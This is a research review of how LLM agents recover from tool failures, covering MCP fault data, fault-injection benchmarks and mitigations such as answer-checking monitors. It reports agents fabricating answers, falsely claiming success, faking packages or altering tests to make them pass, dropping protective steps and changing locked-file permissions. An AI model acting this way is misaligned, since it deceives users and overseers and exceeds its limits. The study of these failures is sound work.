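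The results for unavailable tools are a weak test of switching, because the simulation determined faults separately for each recovery attempt and an "unavailable" tool could work again on the next one. In runs with this fault, the orchestrator succeeded in 75.3% of cases, while retrying succeeded in 64.4% and full replanning in 44.0%. Retrying could hardly have worked so often if the tools had stayed unavailable. Most of these faults were transient in practice, so an agent that never switched could still do fairly well.

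The orchestrator also caught every silently wrong result, while the methods without a check let through 13.2 to 17.6% of them. However, its checker used the tasks' own success criteria, which made errors much easier to detect than they are for an agent that has to judge a plausible price or stock count without those criteria.

None of these runs used a live model, so they don't directly measure what a language model can do. Babu and Agrawal added a small test in which a live model chose the tools, wrote the arguments and composed the answers. All three recovery methods completed every task in the test's 90 runs, so the orchestrator could not have raised the completion rate.

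Having a program switch tools for a model can still reveal something about the model if the tasks are hard enough, because any remaining failures must come from other steps, such as using the new tool or completing the task with its result. The switch rule in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* provided this kind of evidence about Llama-3.1-8B.

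## Failure records from real tool servers

The interventions improved retrying, fixing and stopping more than they improved switching tools. How much this matters in practice depends on which faults agents meet. An agent that simply retries will do well if most faults clear within seconds, but if most last for days, retrying wastes calls and the agent needs either another route or a good reason to stop. The experiments can't show which faults are common in practice, because the researchers chose the mix themselves.

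### Faults that people reported

Iannillo and colleagues looked for a realistic mix of failures in bug reports. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 active public repositories for tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They took up to 200 recent issues and pull requests from each repository. These are discussion threads in which users report problems and developers propose changes. They kept 57,240 threads after removing duplicates, threads about building the software, and threads in other languages.

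GPT-4o then classified each thread by the kind of failure and how long it lasted. It found no failure in 42,411 threads, and another 1,005 were too unclear to use. The fault profile is based on the remaining 13,824 threads, about a quarter of the total.

| Failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Wrong content in the right format | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
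| No response at all | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Content in the wrong format | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Late response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Small error in the content | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |

Overall, 91.3% of the reported faults were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent and only 0.75% were transient.

Two senior researchers also labelled 117 of the threads by hand. Agreement was 0.93 out of 1 on the kind of failure and 0.80 on how long it lasted. These figures appear to compare the researchers with each other, so they are evidence that the categories are clear, but they don't measure how often GPT-4o applied them correctly. The sample took at most five threads from each combination of failure and duration, so it included only five of the 9,075 permanent explicit errors, which make up almost two thirds of the profile.

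### Why bug reports overstate lasting faults

Users are more likely to report failures that persist than ones that go away on a retry. If `book_trip` fails once and works ten seconds later, the user books the flight and doesn't file a report, but if it fails every time, the user reports it and the developer can reproduce the problem. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their result a stress profile. The profile also counts threads rather than failed calls, so a bug that broke one call and a bug that broke a million can each add one thread. It therefore doesn't measure how often tools fail in operation.

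The reporting bias could be large enough to change what an agent should do. The threads contain 104 transient faults and 12,616 permanent ones, so transient faults are less than 1% of the two combined. But if people were 100 times as likely to report a permanent fault as a transient one, the true share would be 45%. By the earlier retry-or-switch calculation, an agent with a weak backup should switch immediately if the share is below 1%, but retry first if it is 45%. Iannillo and colleagues did not measure how strong the bias is.

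Many reported faults may also never reach an agent during a task. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) assigned 419 labels to faults in public issues, and 88% of the labels fell into three categories of configuration and settings. Developers presumably encounter many of these faults while installing the server. The same study surveyed practitioners and found that 53% had encountered faults in tool calls or their execution, but this is again a share of people, not of calls. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) focuses on faults in running servers, using 833 confirmed threads from 473 repositories. It also draws on GitHub, so it probably shares the bias towards faults that persist.

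### How often servers stop working

Checking servers directly avoids the reporting bias. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 remote MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, mainly because of failed deployments that the researchers attribute to incompatible updates.

Two smaller checks also found many unreachable servers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found only 76 of 179 listed servers reachable, including 20 of the 29 in the official registry. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 servers had become unreachable after about three days, although many of these were short-lived deployments that their operators may not have meant to keep.

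Lasting faults are evidently common among public servers, but an agent's developer will usually have chosen servers that work, so the rate at which working servers break is more relevant. The fall from 72.7% to 52.0% is a net loss of about 3% of working servers a week. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls a week to one such server, and 1% of calls hit a temporary fault. It would then meet about one temporary fault a week and one lasting breakdown every eight months. Retrying would matter more often, though a breakdown would be more serious. The 1% is only an assumption, and weekly checks can't measure the real rate.

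Servers also change without breaking. In the code repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and retired another 22.1%. One of their test cases shows how such a change can lead to an internal error. A tool for finding train tickets gained optional parameters for minimum and maximum price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero, got the reply that no trains were available, and kept making faulty calls. The tool had worked correctly, so the remedy was to fix the call, not to look for another ticket service.

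### An experiment based on the reported faults

Iannillo and colleagues built their profile into MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can block, delay or alter the results. At the first tool call of a run, MCP-Injector draws a fault from the profile. If the fault is permanent, it affects every later call to every tool. In the flight example, `book_trip`, `find_flights` and `reserve_seat` would all fail, so the agent would have no working tool to switch to. The experiment therefore tests what agents do when all their tools break, but it doesn't test backup planning.

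The researchers used 25 tasks, each with the tools of one server, and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They ran each model in three agent frameworks, the software that manages the loop of model and tool calls. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through, and three times with faults switched on, for a total of 1,350 runs. Of the 450 runs with faults switched on, 55 never received one. All but nine of the 1,905 faults were permanent, so the experiment barely tests retrying.

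Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most of the loss came from worse answers rather than unfinished runs, since the score still fell by 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults.

A large drop is expected when every tool is broken, but the grading made it larger. In one run, the agent told the user that it couldn't query the map search and offered to try a different approach, and it scored zero on every measure. In another, the agent converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Scores on the unit-conversion task fell by only 19% overall, while scores on a task that needed live game data fell by 97%. Under faults, the score therefore partly measures how much of the answer the model already knew.

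The agents' written reasoning is more informative about self-correction. After a failure, the 120B model typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters or format, then changed the call slightly or tried a similar tool. It did not work out whether the fault was temporary or permanent in any of the traces the researchers examined. In one run, it looked for a formatting mistake through four successive rounds of planning, though it had made no mistake. A habit of self-correction can evidently interfere with handling an external fault, at least when the error message doesn't make the cause clear.

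### What the experiment shows about model size

Under faults, the 120B model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the 20B model (estimated difference −0.009, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). The average score under faults was about 0.40 of the fault-free average, so a difference at either end of the interval would be nearly as large as that share itself. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a benefit from size.

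The two models also did about equally well when nothing was broken. Their average scores on completed runs differed by about 0.2 points, and which model was ahead depended on whether the injector was connected. The experiment can't test ToolMaze's claim that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary success does, because ordinary success hardly improved with size here.

Comparing two models from one family removes some of the differences between developers that complicated the ToolMaze result. A clear enough difference between the two models could disprove the idea that a larger model always tolerates faults better, but it can't establish a trend because it might come from a peculiarity of one model.

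The larger model finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but this is weak evidence that size hurts. About half of the gap existed without faults, and the confidence interval for the whole gap includes zero. Nearly all the unfinished runs hit the time limit, so slower or longer runs may partly explain the gap.

### How much the framework matters

The same two models responded to failures very differently in the three frameworks.

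| Framework | Called the same tool again | Called a different tool | Stopped calling tools | Average faults per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench's planning loop | 21% | 68% | 11% | 8.6 |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% | 2.3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 18% | 33% | 49% | 1.8 |

MCP-Bench's loop prompts the model for a new list of tool calls in every round, while the other two frameworks end the run when the model replies without calling a tool. An agent's tendency to switch therefore depends partly on its framework, which is a good reason to compare models only within the same framework. The 68% may overstate deliberate switching because MCP-Bench's loop can send several calls at once, so the model may have planned some of the "different" calls before it saw the error.

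The evidence that some frameworks handle faults better than others is weaker. Scores in LangChain fell by 4.26 points under faults. The drop was 0.93 points larger in MCP-Bench's loop (confidence interval 0.01 to 1.86) and 0.84 points larger in the OpenAI framework (−0.08 to 1.77). The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and MCP-Bench's loop also had far more faults per run. They call the result suggestive, which seems right. Their suggestion that frameworks matter more than model size is harder to support because the estimate for size is so imprecise.

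### Live tools without planted faults

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real MCP servers. The live services behind the servers could return rate limits, temporary errors and data in unexpected formats, and the researchers added no faults of their own. When a run failed, another model chose the main cause from a list of 11. One of these was failed error recovery, in which the agent responded to a tool error by repeating the same call, looping or giving up.

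Failed recovery was the main cause of 10.3% of about 6,900 failures, or roughly 3.5% of all runs. Stopping before the work was complete (18.7%) and misunderstanding the task (15.1%) each caused more failures. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Tasks passed | Failed recovery as a share of failures | Failed recovery as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
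| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.1% | 18.8% | 7.9% |

Unrecovered tool errors were a minor problem for the stronger models. Bandi and colleagues don't report how many errors the agents overcame, so these figures aren't recovery rates. The unrecovered-error category includes errors that the agent caused and then repeated, so it mixes failed self-correction with failed backup planning. The conditions were also easier than those on the open internet, because the researchers chose stable, well-documented servers and restarted them between tasks.

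*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about agents that used business software through a command line. On ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran into errors about as often in tasks it completed as in tasks it failed. The paper concludes from this that the agent usually recovers from a single failed call. The software ran in a controlled test environment, so the agent's own bad requests probably caused many of the errors.

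The same study includes an unplanned example of a silent failure where another method was available. An agent tried to act on behalf of another user by sending a request to ServiceNow. The server returned a success code, but nothing changed. An agent with a web browser did the same task in two clicks.

Access to both routes helped Claude Opus 4.6 but not Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet completed 73.6% of the ServiceNow tasks by command line, 72.4% by browser and 72.1% with both. Picking the better of its two single-route runs for each task would have given 89.1%, although part of that gain would come from having two attempts. Opus scored 83.0% with both routes, against 79.1% and 77.6% with one. Opus, the stronger model, may have been better at choosing between routes, but nothing was deliberately blocked, so this is only indirect evidence about backup planning.

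*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that most models did worse in runs that contained a tool error than in runs without one. Across models, however, there was no significant correlation between how often calls failed and how many tasks the model completed. Harder tasks could produce both more errors and more failures, so the errors may not cause the failures.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated phone apps instead of live tools. In one part of the benchmark, tools fail at random, and *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, gives a default failure probability of 0.1. At that rate, if each call fails independently, a retry works nine times out of ten. In MCP-Injector, by contrast, almost all faults persist. Neither mix of temporary and persistent faults is based on counts of failures in real use. GPT-5, the best model in the original *Gaia2* results, completed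 35.4% of the tasks in the part with random failures, but those tasks also included changed tools and distracting events, so the score doesn't isolate its response to failures.

### What developers do about outages

Agent frameworks mostly help with retrying calls and reporting errors. Woo and colleagues list the usual options: LangChain has add-ons that handle tool errors and retry calls, OpenAI's framework turns a tool's crash into a message for the model, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets developers add information after a failed call. None of these chooses a substitute tool, so that choice is left to the model or the developer's instructions.

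AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers not to use the same retry policy for every tool. It warns against retrying too aggressively when a tool has failed permanently, retrying too little when the fault is temporary, and having no fallback. This guidance is advice rather than a record of incidents.

Vasilcoi (2026), in *No Agent Left Behind*, gives a developer's view from the software company Orbital. The questions that shaped the team's previous six months included what happens when a software update goes live while an agent is twenty minutes into a task, and how quickly the team notices a silent failure. Such an update interrupts the agent itself, so an experiment that only breaks tools would miss it.

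A fallback can also hide a fault from the people who need to fix it. Saxton (2026), in *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, describes a two-week trial of a new search tool on a home system. The agents had instructions to prefer the new tool and fall back to the old one if necessary. The new tool worked when Saxton called it directly. But when he ran a scheduled job with its normal permissions, the system refused the agent access because nobody had added the new tool to the list of permitted tools.

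Fixing this took a minute. If Saxton hadn't checked, every agent would have followed its instructions to use the old tool, and the trial would have compared the old tool with itself. The only sign would have been one line in each transcript. This is a single anecdote, and the agents had a written fallback, so they didn't have to plan one. But it points to another gap in the public records, because when an agent successfully works around a fault, there may be nobody who knows to report it.

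## Studies of false answers, unsafe detours and justified stopping

An agent that works around a broken tool can leave the user worse off than one that stops. Suppose the user in the flight example will accept only a refundable ticket, and a fourth tool, `check_fare`, looks up the fare rules. If `check_fare` is down and the agent books the seat anyway, it reaches the goal but ignores a condition of the task. If it also tells the user that the ticket is refundable, it has made up a fact. A message such as "I couldn't check the fare rules, so I haven't booked" would be more useful, because the user can still decide what to do.

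Few of the experiments so far can distinguish these endings. The give-up test in *Hell or High Water* counted only turns, and Woo and colleagues' test of a coding agent that was refused access had only six tasks. Several other studies grade the ending itself.

### False answers after a fault

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces a test environment called RetryRealistic, where agents use eight tools to work with real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and an alternative path that the researchers designed. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task.

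Each faulted run has one of nine kinds of fault in a chosen call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are transient, and each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six persist: denied permission, a required login, a missing item, garbled output, partial data and a failing script.

Four models attempted each task three times with every fault that could apply to it, making 2,100 faulted runs. Another model then compared each final answer with the correct one. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

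| Model | Correct | False answer | Honest failure | False answers as a share of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek, but when it failed, it gave a false answer about three times as often, so a model's recovery rate is evidently a poor guide to how often it gives false answers when it fails.

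The paper calls every false answer a fabrication, a broader use of the word than usual. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. It missed a silent failure, but it didn't invent anything. Some false answers may also be ordinary mistakes that would have happened without a fault. The paper's term "honest failure" is broad too, because it includes runs that ended with no answer.

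### Partial data and denied access

How a run ended depended heavily on the fault. The table shows five of the nine, averaged over the four models.

| Fault | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

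Partial data produced the most false answers for every model. When permission was denied, agents mostly failed and said so. They almost never completed those tasks, although each task was supposed to have another path.

The researchers normally stopped agents from changing a locked file's permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek's success rate on the locked-file fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the small Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Changing the permissions repaired a fault in this environment, but on a real system it might override a restriction that somebody had set on purpose, so it isn't clear that a high score here is desirable.

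Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. The kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in false answers and the model 3.8%. Both shares are small, and the comparison depends on which faults and models the researchers chose.

### Accepting bad data at first contact

Kaynar and colleagues propose that false answers come from what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data without question when it first arrives and builds an answer on it. This differs from an agent that keeps retrying, runs short of steps and finally invents an answer.

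Their retry counts fit this idea. Among runs with persistent faults, 7.0% ended in a false answer when the agent had retried a visibly failing call at least three times, compared with 20.7% when it had retried at most once. This difference doesn't show that retrying protects against false answers. Partial data never causes a visible failure, so nearly all runs with partial data fall into the low-retry group. When access was denied, the rate of false answers was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

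When a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a false answer. Repeating the call more often would probably not have helped much, because these faults damage the data on every call. An agent would have needed another source, such as a separate count of the rows, to discover the problem.

The best evidence for silent ingestion comes from an experiment that changed only what the tool returned. At the same point in each of 27 tasks, agents received partial data, an empty result or a message that the data was unavailable. They gave false answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with the message. The false-answer rate was much higher with partial data than with the message for DeepSeek (25% against 0%), but only slightly higher for Llama 3.1 8B (37% against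 33%).

Correct recovery also rose, from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with the message. The tasks and tools were the same, so some agents that could find another route apparently didn't look for one until they knew the first had failed. The 60.5% is far above the 6.6% for denied permission, probably because the message came from a single tool and another could still reach the data, whereas the operating system blocked every tool from opening a locked file.

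Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast when the model had no other way to get the answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and the tool always returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for not answering. With their standard prompt, no responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were dishonest when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value.

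### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues tested a "Monitor" that supervises the agent. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can advise the agent. Before the agent submits its answer, the Monitor also makes four checks:

- A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if it finds none of them.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate it.
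- For sums, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved.
- In the remaining cases, the stronger model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

After an objection, the agent can still revise its answer and submit it once more, which limits the damage from a mistaken objection. This matters because an early version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

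With the full Monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and false answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the researchers removed the model's check of the final answer but kept the programmed checks, correct recovery was 54.7% and false answers were 13.4%. The full Monitor's gains also include the effect of advice from a stronger model, so they overstate the effect of answer-checking alone. With the Monitor, Claude Haiku gave fewer false answers, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

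The Monitor helped much less with partial data, where false answers fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because no error had appeared. The programmed checks also can't catch a total that the agent correctly calculated from incomplete rows, because that total is consistent with everything the tools returned.

### Recognizing that a tool is missing

An agent can't stop for the right reason unless it recognizes that it lacks a tool it needs. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested whether an earlier generation of models could recognize this. Their benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, has 1,749 requests and 906 real tools. For 575 of the requests, the researchers removed a necessary tool from the list before the model started, so nothing failed during the task. They asked each model whether it had the right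 tools, and counted "no" or "I don't know" as recognizing the problem.

| Model | Recognized the missing tool | Passed with the tool missing | Passed with all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 25% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 7% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 28% | 68% |
| Qwen 72B | 3% | 15% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 11% | 28% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2% | 24% | 53% |

GPT-4o answered that it had the right tools in every case where it had them and in 94% of cases where it lacked them, so its answer was almost uninformative. Claude was the only model that usually answered correctly in both situations.

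Recognizing the problem didn't lead to more passes, but the pass rate is a poor measure of response quality here. A model judged whether the final answer solved the user's request, so an honest report of a missing tool would normally fail. With no tools at all, GPT-4o passed 29% of requests, about the same as with one tool missing. Many of its passes probably came from information learned in training, or from answers that satisfied the judge without solving the request.

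The researchers also let the models ask a person for help. This raised Claude's pass rate from 31% to 61% on requests that lacked information, but left it at 25% when tools were missing. Some of the missing tools did things a person could easily do, such as simple arithmetic, so asking was a working backup. Yet Claude asked in only 19% of those cases and GPT-4o in 15%. When no person could easily replace the tool, Claude recognized the problem 85% of the time but asked for help 27% of the time. As with the failing search tool in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the model often judged the situation correctly without changing what it did.

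### Recoveries that drop a safeguard

A correct final result can also hide a bad recovery. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 kinds of task that involved editing files, uploading files or querying databases. Each task required a protective step before the main action, such as copying a file before changing it. The models did the tasks without faults, with randomly placed faults, and with faults aimed at the protective step. The researchers checked what had happened to the files and databases instead of relying on the agents' reports.

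Across 756 runs, agents dropped a safeguard after a fault in 16.5% of runs with targeted faults and 3.6% of runs with random ones. Random faults affected the runs less often, which explains part of the difference. Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where they dropped a safeguard after a fault. A benchmark that scored only completion would count those 39 as successful recoveries.

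Agents also skipped safeguards in 33.5% of runs with no fault, so recovery adds to an existing problem. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but only because it often ignored the safeguard from the start, including in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept its safeguards in all 36 of its targeted-fault runs.

In another experiment with four models, Ma and colleagues added a program that refused any action whose safeguard was missing. The agents had tools for completing the tasks safely, so the experiment tested whether they could find a backup that still met the task's conditions. Safeguards were lost in 97 runs without the program and in none of the 576 runs with it.

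Some models were much better than others at finding a safe route. When the protective step failed and the program only refused unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks and DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36. When the program also explained what was missing and guided the agent, GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 33 and DeepSeek Flash completed all 35. GPT-4o mini's improvement could still be due to chance.

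DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task safely when the program refused unsafe actions. Without the program, it completed all 36 tasks, but only 19 safely. So it could find safe routes but often didn't take them unless the program blocked unsafe ones. Its unsafe recoveries look like a failure to respect the task's conditions rather than a failure to plan.

Ma and colleagues count stopping as correct if no safe route remains or the agent has lost its authority to act. This is a better standard for backup planning than whether the agent reached the goal. A backup route has to work and also meet the conditions that applied to the original one.

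### Working fallbacks, escalation and waiting

An agent that stops may hand the problem to a person, which can be the right response without being a backup plan. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, distinguish such handoffs from backup plans in a study of simulated healthcare work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each did 12 tasks, such as registering patients, five times, for a total of 120 runs. Equipment problems, patients' needs and staff shortages grew steadily worse over the three stages of each run, and the model wrote its plan at every stage.

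The researchers counted a plan as a working fallback only if the agent itself would do something that still advanced the task. For example, when a registration system couldn't synchronize its data, one agent took the patient's name verbally and stored it locally. Calling for staff, waiting, reassuring the patient or keeping a log didn't count.

| What the plan contained | Light | Medium | Heavy |
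|---|---|---|---|
| A working fallback | 104 of 120 | 59 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| A request for human support | 10 of 120 | 111 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Completion that depended on a person | 0 of 120 | 54 of 120 | 88 of 120 |

The script deliberately removed ways to recover at each stage, so these figures don't show that the models got worse at planning under pressure. In one registration example, the manual fallback was unavailable according to the last update, so handing over was reasonable. Retries also count as working fallbacks, so the decline doesn't measure switching alone.

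All 120 plans in the heavy stage sought human support, but only 62 made a specific request of an identifiable person or team. A vague instruction such as "alert staff" leaves someone else to work out who should act and what they should do.

In 49 of the 120 heavy-stage plans, the agent also went beyond its assigned role. For example, one registration agent gave first-aid instructions to a patient with a bleeding hand. The researchers didn't judge whether such actions were appropriate, and a person in that job might well have done the same. Still, this is another case in which an agent that keeps trying to help may exceed its authority.

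Bai and colleagues describe persistence as a dilemma because it can lead to recovery or prolong a failure. Their study can't show which happened more often, because the models only wrote plans and the next update was scripted in advance, regardless of what they proposed.

### Whether persistence leads to false answers

Training or prompting agents to persist might raise completion but also lead to more false answers and dropped safeguards. The evidence is mostly indirect.

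*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason before using tools. Its score on tool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45. But when they gave it requests that needed a tool and provided none, the share of responses that made up a tool or its output rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the score only to 0.28 and the share of made-up responses to 41.4%. A further round of training reduced the share of made-up responses but also made the model less useful.

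That experiment trained reasoning, not persistence, and reasoning doesn't always have this effect. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their agents, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% and correct recovery hardly changed.

Pressure to give an answer can also make agents more likely to misreport a visible tool failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026; not the ToolMaze team) tested how models report a failed tool call to the user. When the request forced a choice, the first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85.0% of responses. The rate was near zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. The requests also differed in content, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. *DecepEval* (2026) likewise found more deception under induced pressure in all three kinds of task it tested.

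In Ma and colleagues' study, repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro more likely to drop safeguards. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the protective step could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern, dropping safeguards in 13, 10 and 11 runs respectively.

Other results suggest that developers can reduce false answers without making agents give up on tasks they could complete. The Monitor raised correct recovery while lowering false answers. Kaynar and colleagues also tested a short instruction to report unavailable data honestly. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, while correct recovery fell only from 45.6% to 44.9%. The instruction didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

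Giving the model an explicit way to report failure also helps. Sethi and colleagues asked their model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a status line before answering, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, asking for separate statements of status, evidence, limitations and next action cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8% across six models and raised the share of useful responses from 74.9% to 98.8%. But the tools failed in every case in both studies, so neither could show whether these formats would make a model reject good data.

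In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a small student study, Matter (2026) asked agents to prepare software projects so that their tests would pass. Two of the projects needed a package that the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, while another could be set up properly. Without safeguards, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each got the tests for the two impossible projects to pass in all 16 runs, which they could do only by faking the package or altering the tests. Adding a way to report the problem made no difference on its own. When Matter also added a clear rule against substitutes and ended the run after a report, neither model cheated in any of 16 runs, and both still completed the project that could be set up properly in every run.

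The same measures worked less well in Repo2Run, an existing agent for this job. Qwen still made the tests pass in 13 of 16 runs. When Matter replaced the agent's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests, the number fell to zero. The new prompt differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that pressure to finish can outweigh an instruction to stop.

Permission to stop may still make an agent more likely to miss another route that exists but is hard to find. Matter's solvable project came with a documented way to set it up, so it didn't test this. In ToolMaze, the warning that allowed GPT-5.5 to stop also seemed to make it less likely to put together a new sequence of tools.
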